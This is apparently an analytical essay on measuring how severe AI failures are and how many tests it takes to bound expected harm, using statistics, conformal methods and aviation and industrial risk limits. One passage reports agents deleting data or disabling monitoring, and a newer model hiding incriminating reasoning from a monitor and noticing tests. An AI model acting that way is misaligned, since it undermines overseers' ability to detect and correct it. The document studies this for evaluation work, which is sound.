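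Severe errors may also have different causes from minor ones. Three raters sorted a sample of 519 answers by type of error. Among errors scoring between 0.5 and 1, 71 percent were failures to recall the right fact and none were fabrications. Among those scoring between 2 and 4, 14 percent were recall failures and 39 percent were fabrications. This difference is partly built into Wang's scale, which reserves scores of 3.5 and above for invented information, so it isn't a good reason to avoid extrapolating between minor and severe errors.

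### When training changes severity

The best evidence that severity can change separately from frequency comes from comparing versions of a model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares two OpenAI models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse dangerous requests, and the other to help as far as it safely could. Outside reviewers, who were not shown OpenAI's own rules, rated the answers to 2,000 real prompts on a four-point scale from safe to unsafe.

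The reviewers put 13 percent of the refusal-trained model's answers on the unsafe half of the scale and 10 percent of those from the model with the new training, a drop of about a quarter. Answers in the worst category fell by a third. The pattern was the same for two released models, o3 and the newer GPT-5. The share of answers on the unsafe half fell from 15 to 10 percent, a drop of a third, while the share in the worst category halved. In both comparisons the new training made failures rarer and the remaining ones milder on average. The first comparison is more informative, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training.

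The difference was larger on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of which only looked dangerous. A language model rated 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the relative gap in moderately or highly harmful answers per prompt was even larger.

In one case, a newer training method may have made failures more frequent but less severe. On openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, it produced slightly more failures than refusal training did. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less harmful, but they did not quantify the tradeoff. The refusal-trained model would do better on these requests under a frequency-weighted test, but if the researchers are right, the other model might do better under a severity-weighted one.

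OpenAI has since reported severity for agents in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. For each task, the researchers kept the conversation up to the last turn and had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol complete it, while another model imitated the computer system's responses. An automated monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off monitoring. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a wider plan against the user's wishes.

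| Severity of flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks | −30% |
| 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | −53% |
| 4 | none | none | |

Severe flags fell by more than mild ones. If they had fallen by the same 30 percent, Astra would have had about 51 severe flags instead of 34. With numbers this small, chance could account for some of that difference, but Astra does seem to have improved in both how often it fails and how badly.

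The monitor's results may make Astra look better than it is, though. The monitor judged misbehaviour partly by reading each model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things there. On 9.6 percent of tasks, Astra also showed signs of knowing it was being tested, against 2.8 percent for Sol. When the researchers left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, the drop in level 3 flags was slightly larger, at about 57 percent. That eases the concern about test awareness, but not the one about written reasoning.

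Reporting both rates is still unusual. Most of the card's other safety tests give a single yes-or-no rate on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that those rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Announcements also tend to leave out one of the two. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day, says Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as Sol, but does not mention that the monitor flagged milder misbehaviour on more than one task in eight.

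### What the grades measure

Nearly all of these results depend on consistent severity grades, which come more often from models than from people. In *ERRORQUAKE*, two model graders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three human raters scored 0.66. In a pilot of 100 answers, the model graders caught every answer that a human expert considered severe, but fewer than a fifth of the answers they scored at 2.5 or more were severe in the expert's view. The model graders are therefore useful for finding answers for a human to check, but using their scores alone to count a model's severe errors could give a total about five times too high.

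The choice of scale also matters. The expert in the pilot could reliably tell apart only six of the nine levels. But when Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of models by b correlated at only 0.16 with the original. The results about b seem to depend on distinctions that people can't reliably make.

Models also judge the severity of errors differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people rated colour errors 20 points less severe than age errors, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated the two almost the same. GPT-4o also rated errors 32 points more severe when it saw the text without an image, which made almost no difference to people's ratings. Using GPT-4o's ratings as severity weights would therefore make Q depend on the format of the test as well as the harm.

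Even a perfectly consistent grade might not track harm. An invented book scores 4 on Wang's scale, while a wrong drug dose in an otherwise correct answer could score much lower and kill someone. The grading scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* combines severity with likelihood, as expected harm requires, but it labels an answer negligible if harm is extremely unlikely, no matter how bad the harm would be.

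*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) grades AI medical advice by a measure closer to real harm. It uses 100 real cases in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with altered details. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for the good or harm each would do the patient. The AI systems gave advice that could lead to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system.

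Most of the severe errors were omissions, where the system left out something the patient needed. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing and found the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than for any of the AI systems. This confirms the earlier doubt about treating refusals as harmless. In *SHARP*, however, a model can lower its risk score by refusing to answer, as Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge.

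An eightfold range in severe errors doesn't show that one system's errors are worse on average than another's, since a system could reach 24.6 percent just by making more errors of every kind. The range also shows that doctors can grade consequences well enough to compare systems. Their ratings of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions were within two points of each other 95.5 percent of the time.

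None of these studies checked whether a model's answers harmed anyone in practice. Their grades can support a claim that one model fails worse than another on the same test, provided the gap is larger than the graders' errors. They can't supply the severity weight w, because they only rank failures and don't measure how many times worse a grade of 4 is than a grade of 2.

Whether bad advice injures someone also depends on the person who receives it. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote treatment plans with and without AI help. The doctors with access to AI did better, but they often left out good recommendations the AI had made. Doctors presumably reject some bad recommendations too, and the number of patients harmed depends on how many they reject.

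## How many tests does it take to bound expected harm?

Common errors are a poor guide to severe ones, so a developer who wants to bound expected harm has to test for severe failures directly. The number of tests depends mostly on how the developer picks the requests. In the running example of everyday, sensitive and critical requests, picking them by frequency takes about ten billion tests, while picking them by harm takes about 1,200.

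### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random, runs the system on each, and sees no failures. If the true failure probability is p, a clean run like this has probability (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out any p so large that a clean run would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

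**If n independent tests show no failures, then with 95 percent confidence p is at most about 3/n.**

Three hundred tests without a failure are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 percent, and three million are enough for a limit of one in a million. A vehicle that has driven a million miles without a failure would therefore need two million more failure-free miles to support a limit of one failure per million miles at the same confidence.

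Nazeri and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which divides the 5 percent between an upper and a lower limit, so the upper limit is about 3.7/n. They let Microsoft's Phi-4 model write a thousand tokens (word fragments) in reply to one request about explosives, enough for about a dozen answers. None was harmful, but the upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer was still 26 percent.

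A system's true failure probability has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the probability equals the limit, the system gets through the tests without a failure only 5 percent of the time. At a tenth of the limit it passes 74 percent of the time, and to pass 95 percent of the time its failure probability has to be almost 60 times lower than the limit. A tester can allow a failure or two by running more tests. One failure in n tests gives a limit of about 4.7/n.

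### Testing by frequency and testing by harm

In the running example, an everyday failure does 1 unit of harm, a sensitive failure 1,000 and a critical failure 100 million. One request in a thousand is sensitive and one in ten million is critical. Suppose the developer wants to show that expected harm is at most 0.03 units per request, the same level as Model 1.

If the tester draws requests from P, in proportion to their frequency, a clean run doesn't show which requests would have caused the failures it missed. Those failures could all be critical, so a limit on the failure rate alone has to be as low as three in ten billion. By the rule of three, establishing that limit takes ten billion clean tests. A person who spent a minute checking each answer would need 19,000 years. ChatGPT handled ten billion messages in four days in mid-2025, so a large service can collect the sample easily, but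 only after releasing the system.

If the tester draws from Q instead, expected harm is the mean weight, 12, times the failure probability under Q. That probability has to be at most 0.03 / 12 = 0.0025, which takes 3 / 0.0025 = 1,200 tests to show. About 1,000 of these would be critical requests, about 100 everyday ones and about 100 sensitive ones. At a minute each, one person could check the answers in 20 hours.

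Both samples contain 1,000 critical requests, since one in ten million of the ten billion requests is critical. Those 1,000 tests provide nearly all the evidence for the bound in both cases, and the rest of the ten billion are needed only because critical requests turn up so rarely by chance.

One formula covers both samples. Let T(x) be the probability that the tester picks request x. After n clean tests, the failure probability under T is at most about 3/n, and therefore:

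**expected harm ≤ (3/n) × the largest value of P(x) × w(x) / T(x)**

The ratio P(x) × w(x) / T(x) compares the harm at stake on a request with the probability that the tester draws it. If T is P, the ratio is just w(x), and its largest value is 100 million. If T is Q, the ratio is 12 for every request. No other T has a smaller maximum, because the ratio's average under T is always the mean weight, 12, and a maximum can't be smaller than an average. So a run with no failures gives the strongest limit on expected harm when the tests are drawn from Q.

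### What the saving depends on

For the frequency-weighted test, the tester only has to know the largest weight. For the severity-weighted test, the tester has to know which requests are critical and how common they are, and the result is unreliable if either is wrong.

Suppose critical requests are ten times more common than the tester thought, at one in a million. The harm at stake from them is then 100 units per request instead of 10, but they still make up 83 percent of the tests, so the largest ratio rises from 12 to 120. After 1,200 clean tests, the developer would report a limit of 0.03, but the results would only support a limit of 0.3. Underestimating the severity weight tenfold would have the same effect, because the ratio depends on the product of frequency and weight.

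A developer with an existing product can estimate the frequency from its logs. A billion logged requests would contain about 100 critical ones, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Finding them is hard, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary request in 10,000 would produce about 100,000 false alarms along with the 100 real cases, and somebody would have to read them all. The rate can also change after release. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their requests to the model, and that people may use a more capable model in new settings.

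The tester also has to write critical requests that resemble real ones, because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19 percent chance for one of its paraphrases, which is about 200,000 times higher. If testers write 1,000 critical requests in the same careful style and see no failures, the result is evidence about that style, and real users may phrase things differently.

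The biggest gap is requests that nobody thought of. If T(x) is zero for some kind of request, the ratio is infinite and the tests put no limit on the harm it could do. Drawing half the tests from P and half from Q is a sensible precaution. Reaching the same limit for the known kinds then takes at most twice as many tests, 2,400 instead of 1,200, and the half drawn from P gives some, but weak, protection against unforeseen kinds. If an unforeseen kind of request could do 100 million units of harm per failure, 2,400 tests without a failure would limit its contribution only to about 250,000 units per request. Getting that down to 0.03 again takes billions of tests, so the large reduction in tests applies only to catastrophes that somebody has anticipated.

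### The best tests for estimating harm

A test run with no failures gives an upper bound on expected harm. A developer who expects some failures may want to estimate expected harm instead. The best test distribution then depends on both where failures are likely and how harmful they would be.

Importance sampling is the standard technique. The tester draws some requests more often than users send them, then corrects the average to account for this. For each sampled request x, the tester records P(x) × w(x) / T(x) if the system fails and 0 otherwise. The average of these records is an unbiased estimate of expected harm as long as T gives some chance to every request that could contribute to that harm. Under this condition, the choice of T affects only how much the estimate varies from one test campaign to the next, and the best T minimizes this variation.

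1. Let θ(x) be the tester's estimate, before testing, of the chance that the system fails on x.
2. The variance of one record is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The average is expected harm, which doesn't depend on T, so the tester only has to minimise the average square.
3. The average square is the sum over all requests of T(x) × θ(x) × (P(x) × w(x) / T(x))², which simplifies to the sum of θ(x) × P(x)² × w(x)² / T(x).
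4. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one request to another can't reduce this sum. That requires θ(x) × P(x)² × w(x)² / T(x)² to be the same for every request.

Taking the square root gives:

**best T(x) is proportional to P(x) × w(x) × √θ(x)**

If the tester has no idea where failures are more likely, θ is the same everywhere and the best distribution is Q. Otherwise, the tester gives more tests to requests where failures are more likely, scaling Q by the square root of θ. If failures are 100 times more likely on one kind of request, it should get ten times as many tests as it would based on its harm at stake alone.

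The table shows how many tests it takes to estimate the expected harm of the two models in the running example with a standard error of 10 percent.

| Test distribution | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P (by frequency) | 110 billion | 10 billion |
| Q (by frequency × harm) | 40,000 | 1,100 |
| Best for that model | 30,000 | 940 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from switching from P to Q. Knowing the model's weak spots reduces the number of tests by a further quarter for Model 1 and by less for Model 2. The best distribution for Model 1 puts 61 percent of tests on critical requests.

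A wrong guess about θ can hurt the estimate far more than a right guess helps it. Suppose the tester of Model 2 assumes that it fails on 1 percent of everyday and sensitive requests, but on only one critical request in a billion. The formula then gives critical requests about 0.16 percent of the tests, or one or two in a campaign of 1,000. Model 2 actually fails on 10 percent of critical requests, but the tester has an 85 percent chance of seeing no critical failure. In that case the estimate is about 0.002 units per request, when the true value is 1.0. The estimator is still unbiased, because its estimate is far too high in the remaining 15 percent of campaigns, but a developer who runs only one campaign will probably get the low estimate. A tester who isn't sure about θ should stay close to Q.

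Gutjahr solved this problem for ordinary software in 1995 by using importance sampling and finding the test distribution that gives an unbiased estimate of expected cost with the smallest variance. The paper extended reliability measures by Nelson (1973) and by Weiss and Weyuker (1988) to account for how severe failures are.

Software testers used a rougher version of the same idea. John Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, describes testing a call-forwarding service at AT&T with 500 test cases. Forwarding faxes made up 17 percent of use, so it got 85 of them. Testers ran each operation at a frequency based mainly on use, with adjustments for critical operations, though Musa gave no formula for the adjustments. He also thought that errors in the usage estimates mattered little compared with the benefit of having estimates. That is reasonable for a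 phone service whose common operations cause most of the trouble, but much less safe for severity-weighted tests, where a tenfold underestimate of how often one rare kind of request occurs can make the limit on expected harm ten times too low.

### Guarantees for losses instead of failures

The rule of three applies to yes-or-no failures, but harm comes in degrees. Conformal risk control limits an average loss, where each loss can be any number up to a known cap B. Unlike a plain test, it adjusts the system until the limit holds.

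Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a system that has a caution setting. For a chatbot, this could be the threshold at which a filter withholds an answer. The developer collects n example cases and works out the loss on each one at every setting. The method then picks the least cautious setting that satisfies:

**(total loss on the n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

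Here α is the average loss the developer is willing to accept. B is the largest possible loss, which stands in for the next user's case because nobody has seen it yet. The guarantee holds because the next case comes from the same source as the n examples, in no special order, so it is equally likely to be any one of the n + 1 cases. If the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α, so is the expected loss on the next one.

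This assumed worst case sets a minimum number of examples. Even if none of the n cases shows any loss, the total still contains B, so B / (n + 1) has to be at most α:

**n ≥ B/α − 1**

In the running example, with cases drawn by frequency, the cap is 100 million and α is 0.03, so the developer needs about 3.3 billion examples. With cases drawn from Q, the loss becomes a score between 0 and 1 and α becomes 0.0025, so the developer needs 399. Both numbers are about a third of what the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker. The rule of three gives a bound that holds in 95 percent of test campaigns, whereas conformal risk control limits the average loss over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn. A developer who calibrates once could be unlucky and get a setting whose expected loss is above α.

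With too few examples, the method picks the most cautious setting, which for a chatbot could mean refusing everything. Two of the method's conditions are that more caution never increases the loss and that the loss at the most cautious setting is at most α in every case. Neither holds if refusing an urgent medical question can hurt someone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the first condition, the method can allow an expected loss arbitrarily close to the cap.

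Their experiments allow much more loss than a limit on catastrophes would. In one, the system marks the tumour pixels in medical images, and the loss is the share of tumour pixels it misses. With 1,000 example images and α set at 10 percent, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 percent. That is close to the 10 percent allowed, so the guarantee adds little needless caution. But with the loss capped at 1, the minimum for this α is only nine examples.

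*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies the method to language models. A main model, chosen for helpfulness or low cost, scores the possible answers. If the top score leads the others by enough, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, a more cautious model chooses from the main model's shortlist. Conformal risk control sets the required lead. The approach treats both models as black boxes and needs only a few hundred examples, so it is practical for a company that rents its models. But with a cap of 1 and 300 examples, α can't be lower than 1/301. If a loss of 1 stood for 100 million units of harm and the examples came from ordinary traffic, the lowest possible limit would be about 330,000 units per request. Examples drawn from Q would lower it to about 0.04 units.

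A developer can reweight ordinary examples instead of drawing from Q. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to calibrate on one distribution and get a guarantee under another. Their simpler version multiplies each loss by the ratio of the two distributions. In the running example, this ratio is about 8.3 million for critical requests, so the cap on the loss rises by the same factor and the developer again needs 3.3 billion examples.

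Their other version sets the caution separately for each new request. Suppose a developer calibrates it on a million ordinary requests, none of them critical. When a critical request arrives, its weight is about 50 times that of the whole sample. The formula can't keep the weighted loss below α, so the system falls back on its most cautious setting and refuses the request. Ordinary requests still get a setting based on the sample. Refusing the kind of request that nobody has tested is sensible if refusals are harmless.

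The standard method uses the same B at every setting, which can be stricter than necessary because a cautious system may be unable to cause a loss anywhere near that large. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points this out and gives a construction that improves on any valid method of this kind, including the standard one. The gain could be large for severe harms, since the minimum number of examples is proportional to B. The loss must still have a known cap, though, because no number of examples is enough if nobody can say how bad the worst case is.

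### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

Testers can also try to estimate very small failure probabilities with far fewer tests than the rule of three requires. Several groups have tried this for language models since 2024. Most of their methods produce estimates, which can be too low, and nearly all count failures without regard to severity.

The simplest approach is to look for patterns in the failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million random tests. They gave three models school maths problems whose numbers they could vary, and found that a few numbers caused most of the mistakes. On one problem, about 82 percent of the mistakes by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from particular values, such as those that required multiplying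 35 by 43. Concentrating on the values that caused trouble cut the number of tests needed by a factor of up to 156. In the formula for the best test distribution, they used θ and left out w, which is harmless for school arithmetic because every wrong answer is equally wrong. They also gave all the possible numbers equal weight, so their failure rates describe the problems they generated and not anyone's actual use.

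Jones and colleagues use the worst requests in a small sample to predict what would happen in a sample up to 1,000 times larger. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, and convert each of the ten highest probabilities p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they fit that line and extend it. With a sample of 1,000 requests, they can fit the line between the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent, then use it to predict the elicitation probability at the top 0.001 percent, which a developer would meet about once in 100,000 requests.

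The researchers tested this by generating 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Forecasts of the chance that at least one answer in a large deployment would be harmful were less accurate, and were off by a factor of about 20 on average when based on 1,000 requests. Forecasts for the worst request were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

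These errors would carry over to expected harm. If Model 1 failed on critical requests ten times as often as forecast, its expected harm would be 0.12 instead of 0.03. Jones and colleagues also treat each behaviour as present or absent, and in most of their experiments they measured the probability of one fixed sentence. That test can't score a vague hint and a usable recipe differently. A developer could forecast several behaviours of different severity and multiply each forecast by its severity weight, but the forecasts have no confidence limits.

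**Sampling from a steered model.** Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that one fixed request gets a harmful answer, using importance sampling over answers instead of requests. They average the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it reads and writes) over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then steer the model toward misbehavior by adding the difference to its activations as it writes. They collect answers from the steered model, have another model judge them, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the steered one.

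With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have had only a 5 percent chance of producing even one harmful answer in 500 tries. Overall, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers rarely have, and the researchers tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

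Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted any score of 0.75 or more as harmful. This cutoff unnecessarily discards information about severity. If they had multiplied the ratio by the score itself, the same procedure would have estimated the average score, which is the quantity needed for expected harm. It would be harder to turn a judge's score into a real severity weight.

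Nazeri and colleagues also study one fixed request, but they prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers form a tree. Their algorithm follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total may be too low, because the algorithm can miss harmful answers, but it never exceeds the true probability.

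For one request about bomb-making to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the researchers used a thousand tokens of computation to prove that the chance of a harmful answer was at least four in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful and gave an upper limit of 5 percent, more than 100,000 times the lower limit. The true chance lies between the two. A lower limit can show that a system is unacceptable, but not that it is safe enough. Adding up lower limits over many requests, each multiplied by the request's frequency and weight, would give a minimum for expected harm. For this request, the researchers treated an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so an answer that mentioned one in passing counted the same as full instructions.

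All of these methods work by finding failures or requests that come close to them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe even if nobody can find a request that causes one. Its example is a detector that sounds an alarm only when 20 features of an action are all extreme at once. If each feature is extreme one time in a hundred, and the features are independent, the chance of an alarm is 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not feasibly measure a probability that small, but someone who understood how the detector works could calculate it.

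*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ideas of this sort on very small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token as its next word when the input was random text of a given type. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about four billion inputs. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

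Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token more likely, gave the best results. Another method split the model's final activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every value of one with every value of the other, which turned 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. It beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still wanted to pursue methods that don't rely on search, because search can fail even when the probability can be calculated. For example, a model that scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash function would produce each output with a predictable frequency, but nobody could find an input that produced a chosen output.

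*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. This is the worst kind of error for a severity-weighted guarantee, because a catastrophic failure with an estimated probability of zero adds nothing to the estimate of expected harm, however large its weight. The paper proposes a way to score estimates that accounts for both underestimates, which can hide real failures, and overestimates, which can waste testers' time. The score reflects the consequences of a bad estimate but not the harm done by the failure itself.

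The clearest success without search is in a much simpler setting, small untrained neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a mathematical description of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, approximately how the activations are distributed, without running any inputs through the network. They compared this method with ordinary sampling, using compute equal to 5,695 runs. At probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times too low for that many runs to detect, the method's typical error was under 30 percent. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too low to detect.

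This method could take severity into account, because it estimates an average loss and the loss can be any simple formula applied to the network's output. It is intended for rare, very costly events, which ordinary training may never come across. A model trained on calculated estimates could learn to avoid such an event without having seen it. But the guarantees cover random networks, not trained ones, and the method needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. That is possible for board games or simulated physics, but nobody has a formula for what people ask a chatbot.

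## Can each level of severity have its own limit?

To bound expected harm, a developer needs a severity weight for every kind of failure, which means deciding, for example, how many spoiled emails are as bad as a death. Aviation regulators avoid that decision by sorting failures into severity tiers and limiting how often each tier may occur. Safety regulators similarly limit how often accidents with a given number of deaths may occur, and financial firms often limit the average loss over their worst cases.

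### Aviation's one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a limit for each level of severity for airliners. Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has five classes of failure condition (a state that equipment failures can put an aircraft in).

| Class | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
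| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The limits are approximate. The FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to twice the limit for a major condition and three times the limit for the two worst classes, or sometimes more. It requires no calculation for minor conditions.

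The figure of 10⁻⁹ dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding the probabilities of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

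By the rule of three, manufacturers would need three billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so they calculate the rate instead. The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so at least two things have to go wrong. If two parts fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Manufacturers also have to check that a fire, a maintenance mistake or a design error couldn't disable both parts at once.

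An AI developer could try the same approach by adding a filter. Model 2 from the running example fails on 10 percent of critical requests, which make up one request in ten million, so its critical failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per request. A filter that independently missed one in 100 of these failures would cut the rate to 10⁻¹⁰. But wording that gets a dangerous request past the model may also get the answer past the filter, and then the true rate could be close to 10⁻⁸.

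The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Misuse of a chatbot is similarly hard to predict, so a regulator might do better to require specific safeguards against it than to limit its probability.

### Applying the limit to a chatbot

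Suppose a regulator allows 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per request and counts every failure on a critical request as catastrophic. Model 1 fails on 0.1 percent of critical requests, so its catastrophic failure rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per request, which meets the limit. Model 2's rate is 10⁻⁸, which exceeds it. An overall failure limit of 0.5 percent gave the opposite result. The regulator also only needs to know that a critical failure belongs in the top tier, not that it does 100 million units of harm.

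Testing each tier separately takes few tests if the developer knows how common each kind of request is. A limit of 10⁻⁹ critical failures per request works out to a 1 percent failure rate on critical requests, which takes 300 clean tests to show with 95 percent confidence. Suppose the regulator also allows everyday failures on 2 percent of all requests and sensitive failures on 2 in 100,000. Each of these limits works out to a 2 percent failure rate on requests of that kind, and each takes 150 clean tests to show. That makes 600 tests in total, but the developer needs about 820 to be 95 percent confident that all three limits hold at once.

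With the severity weights from the example, a model exactly at all three limits would cause an average of 0.14 units of harm per request. About 260 clean tests drawn from Q would be enough to show that expected harm is no higher than this. Testing by tier therefore takes about three times as many tests, but the developer learns something about each kind of failure and doesn't need to know the weights.

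The result also depends on how finely the regulator divides critical failures. Aviation's limit applies to each failure condition separately. If the regulator sorted critical failures into ten kinds, such as poisonings and explosions, and gave each kind its own limit of 10⁻⁹, Model 2 could pass as long as its failures were spread evenly among them.

A large chatbot could also meet aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ and still fall far short of aviation's standard, because it handles so many requests. The FAA uses 10⁻⁹ for events that nobody expects to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT was handling in mid-2025, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per request would produce two or three catastrophic failures a day. Even Model 1 would have one every four days. The rate would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ for a 90 percent chance of no such failure in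 ten years at that volume.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noted that AI developers' safety policies set thresholds for what a model could do, such as help someone acquire a biological weapon, but no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. They thought risk limits were better in principle but estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base decisions on, so they recommended using risk limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still described the use of established risk management methods for the most advanced AI as comparatively limited.

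### Limits on deaths

Some safety regulators set a limit for every possible number of deaths. They use an FN-curve, which shows, for each number N, how often a plant's accidents are likely to kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant passes if its curve never rises above the line.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has used a limit of this kind. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site was intolerable if such an accident was expected more than once in 5,000 years. The figure came from a study of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the limit to other death tolls by making the allowed frequency inversely proportional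 to the number of deaths. That gives 10⁻³ a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people and 10⁻⁵ a year for those that kill 1,000 or more.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such lines give inconsistent judgements. For example, suppose a company has designs for two plants and will build one. For simplicity, suppose also that every accident kills either exactly 10 people or exactly 1,000.

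| | Accidents a year killing 10 or more | Accidents a year killing 1,000 or more | Result | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | | |
| Plant A | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | Rejected | 0.016 |
| Plant B | 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Rejected | 0.016 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Accepted | 0.016 |
| A plant exactly at both limits | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | Accepted | 0.020 |

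The regulator rejects Plant A for having too many small accidents and Plant B for having too many large ones, though each is well within the other limit. It accepts a plan to toss a coin and build whichever plant wins, because the average rates of small and large accidents are both within their limits. Yet the plan is certain to produce a plant the regulator has rejected. The regulator would also accept a plant that is likely to kill more people than either A or B.

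Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with two systems. One has an accident that kills 10 people every ten years on average, and the other has one that kills 100 people every hundred years on average. The limit for each system is 1/N accidents a year that kill N or more people, so both are exactly at the limit. The combined limit is 2/N. Together, the systems have 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.01 that kill 100 or more, against a limit of 0.02. The pair therefore reaches at most 55 percent of its limit. A regulator would think the systems had no margin if they were judged separately but plenty if they were judged together.

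A regulator could avoid the coin-toss problem by waiting to see which plant the company builds. That is harder with AI, because a service can send each request to one of two models at random, which makes the mixture the product. Two models that each broke one tier's limit could meet every limit when combined.

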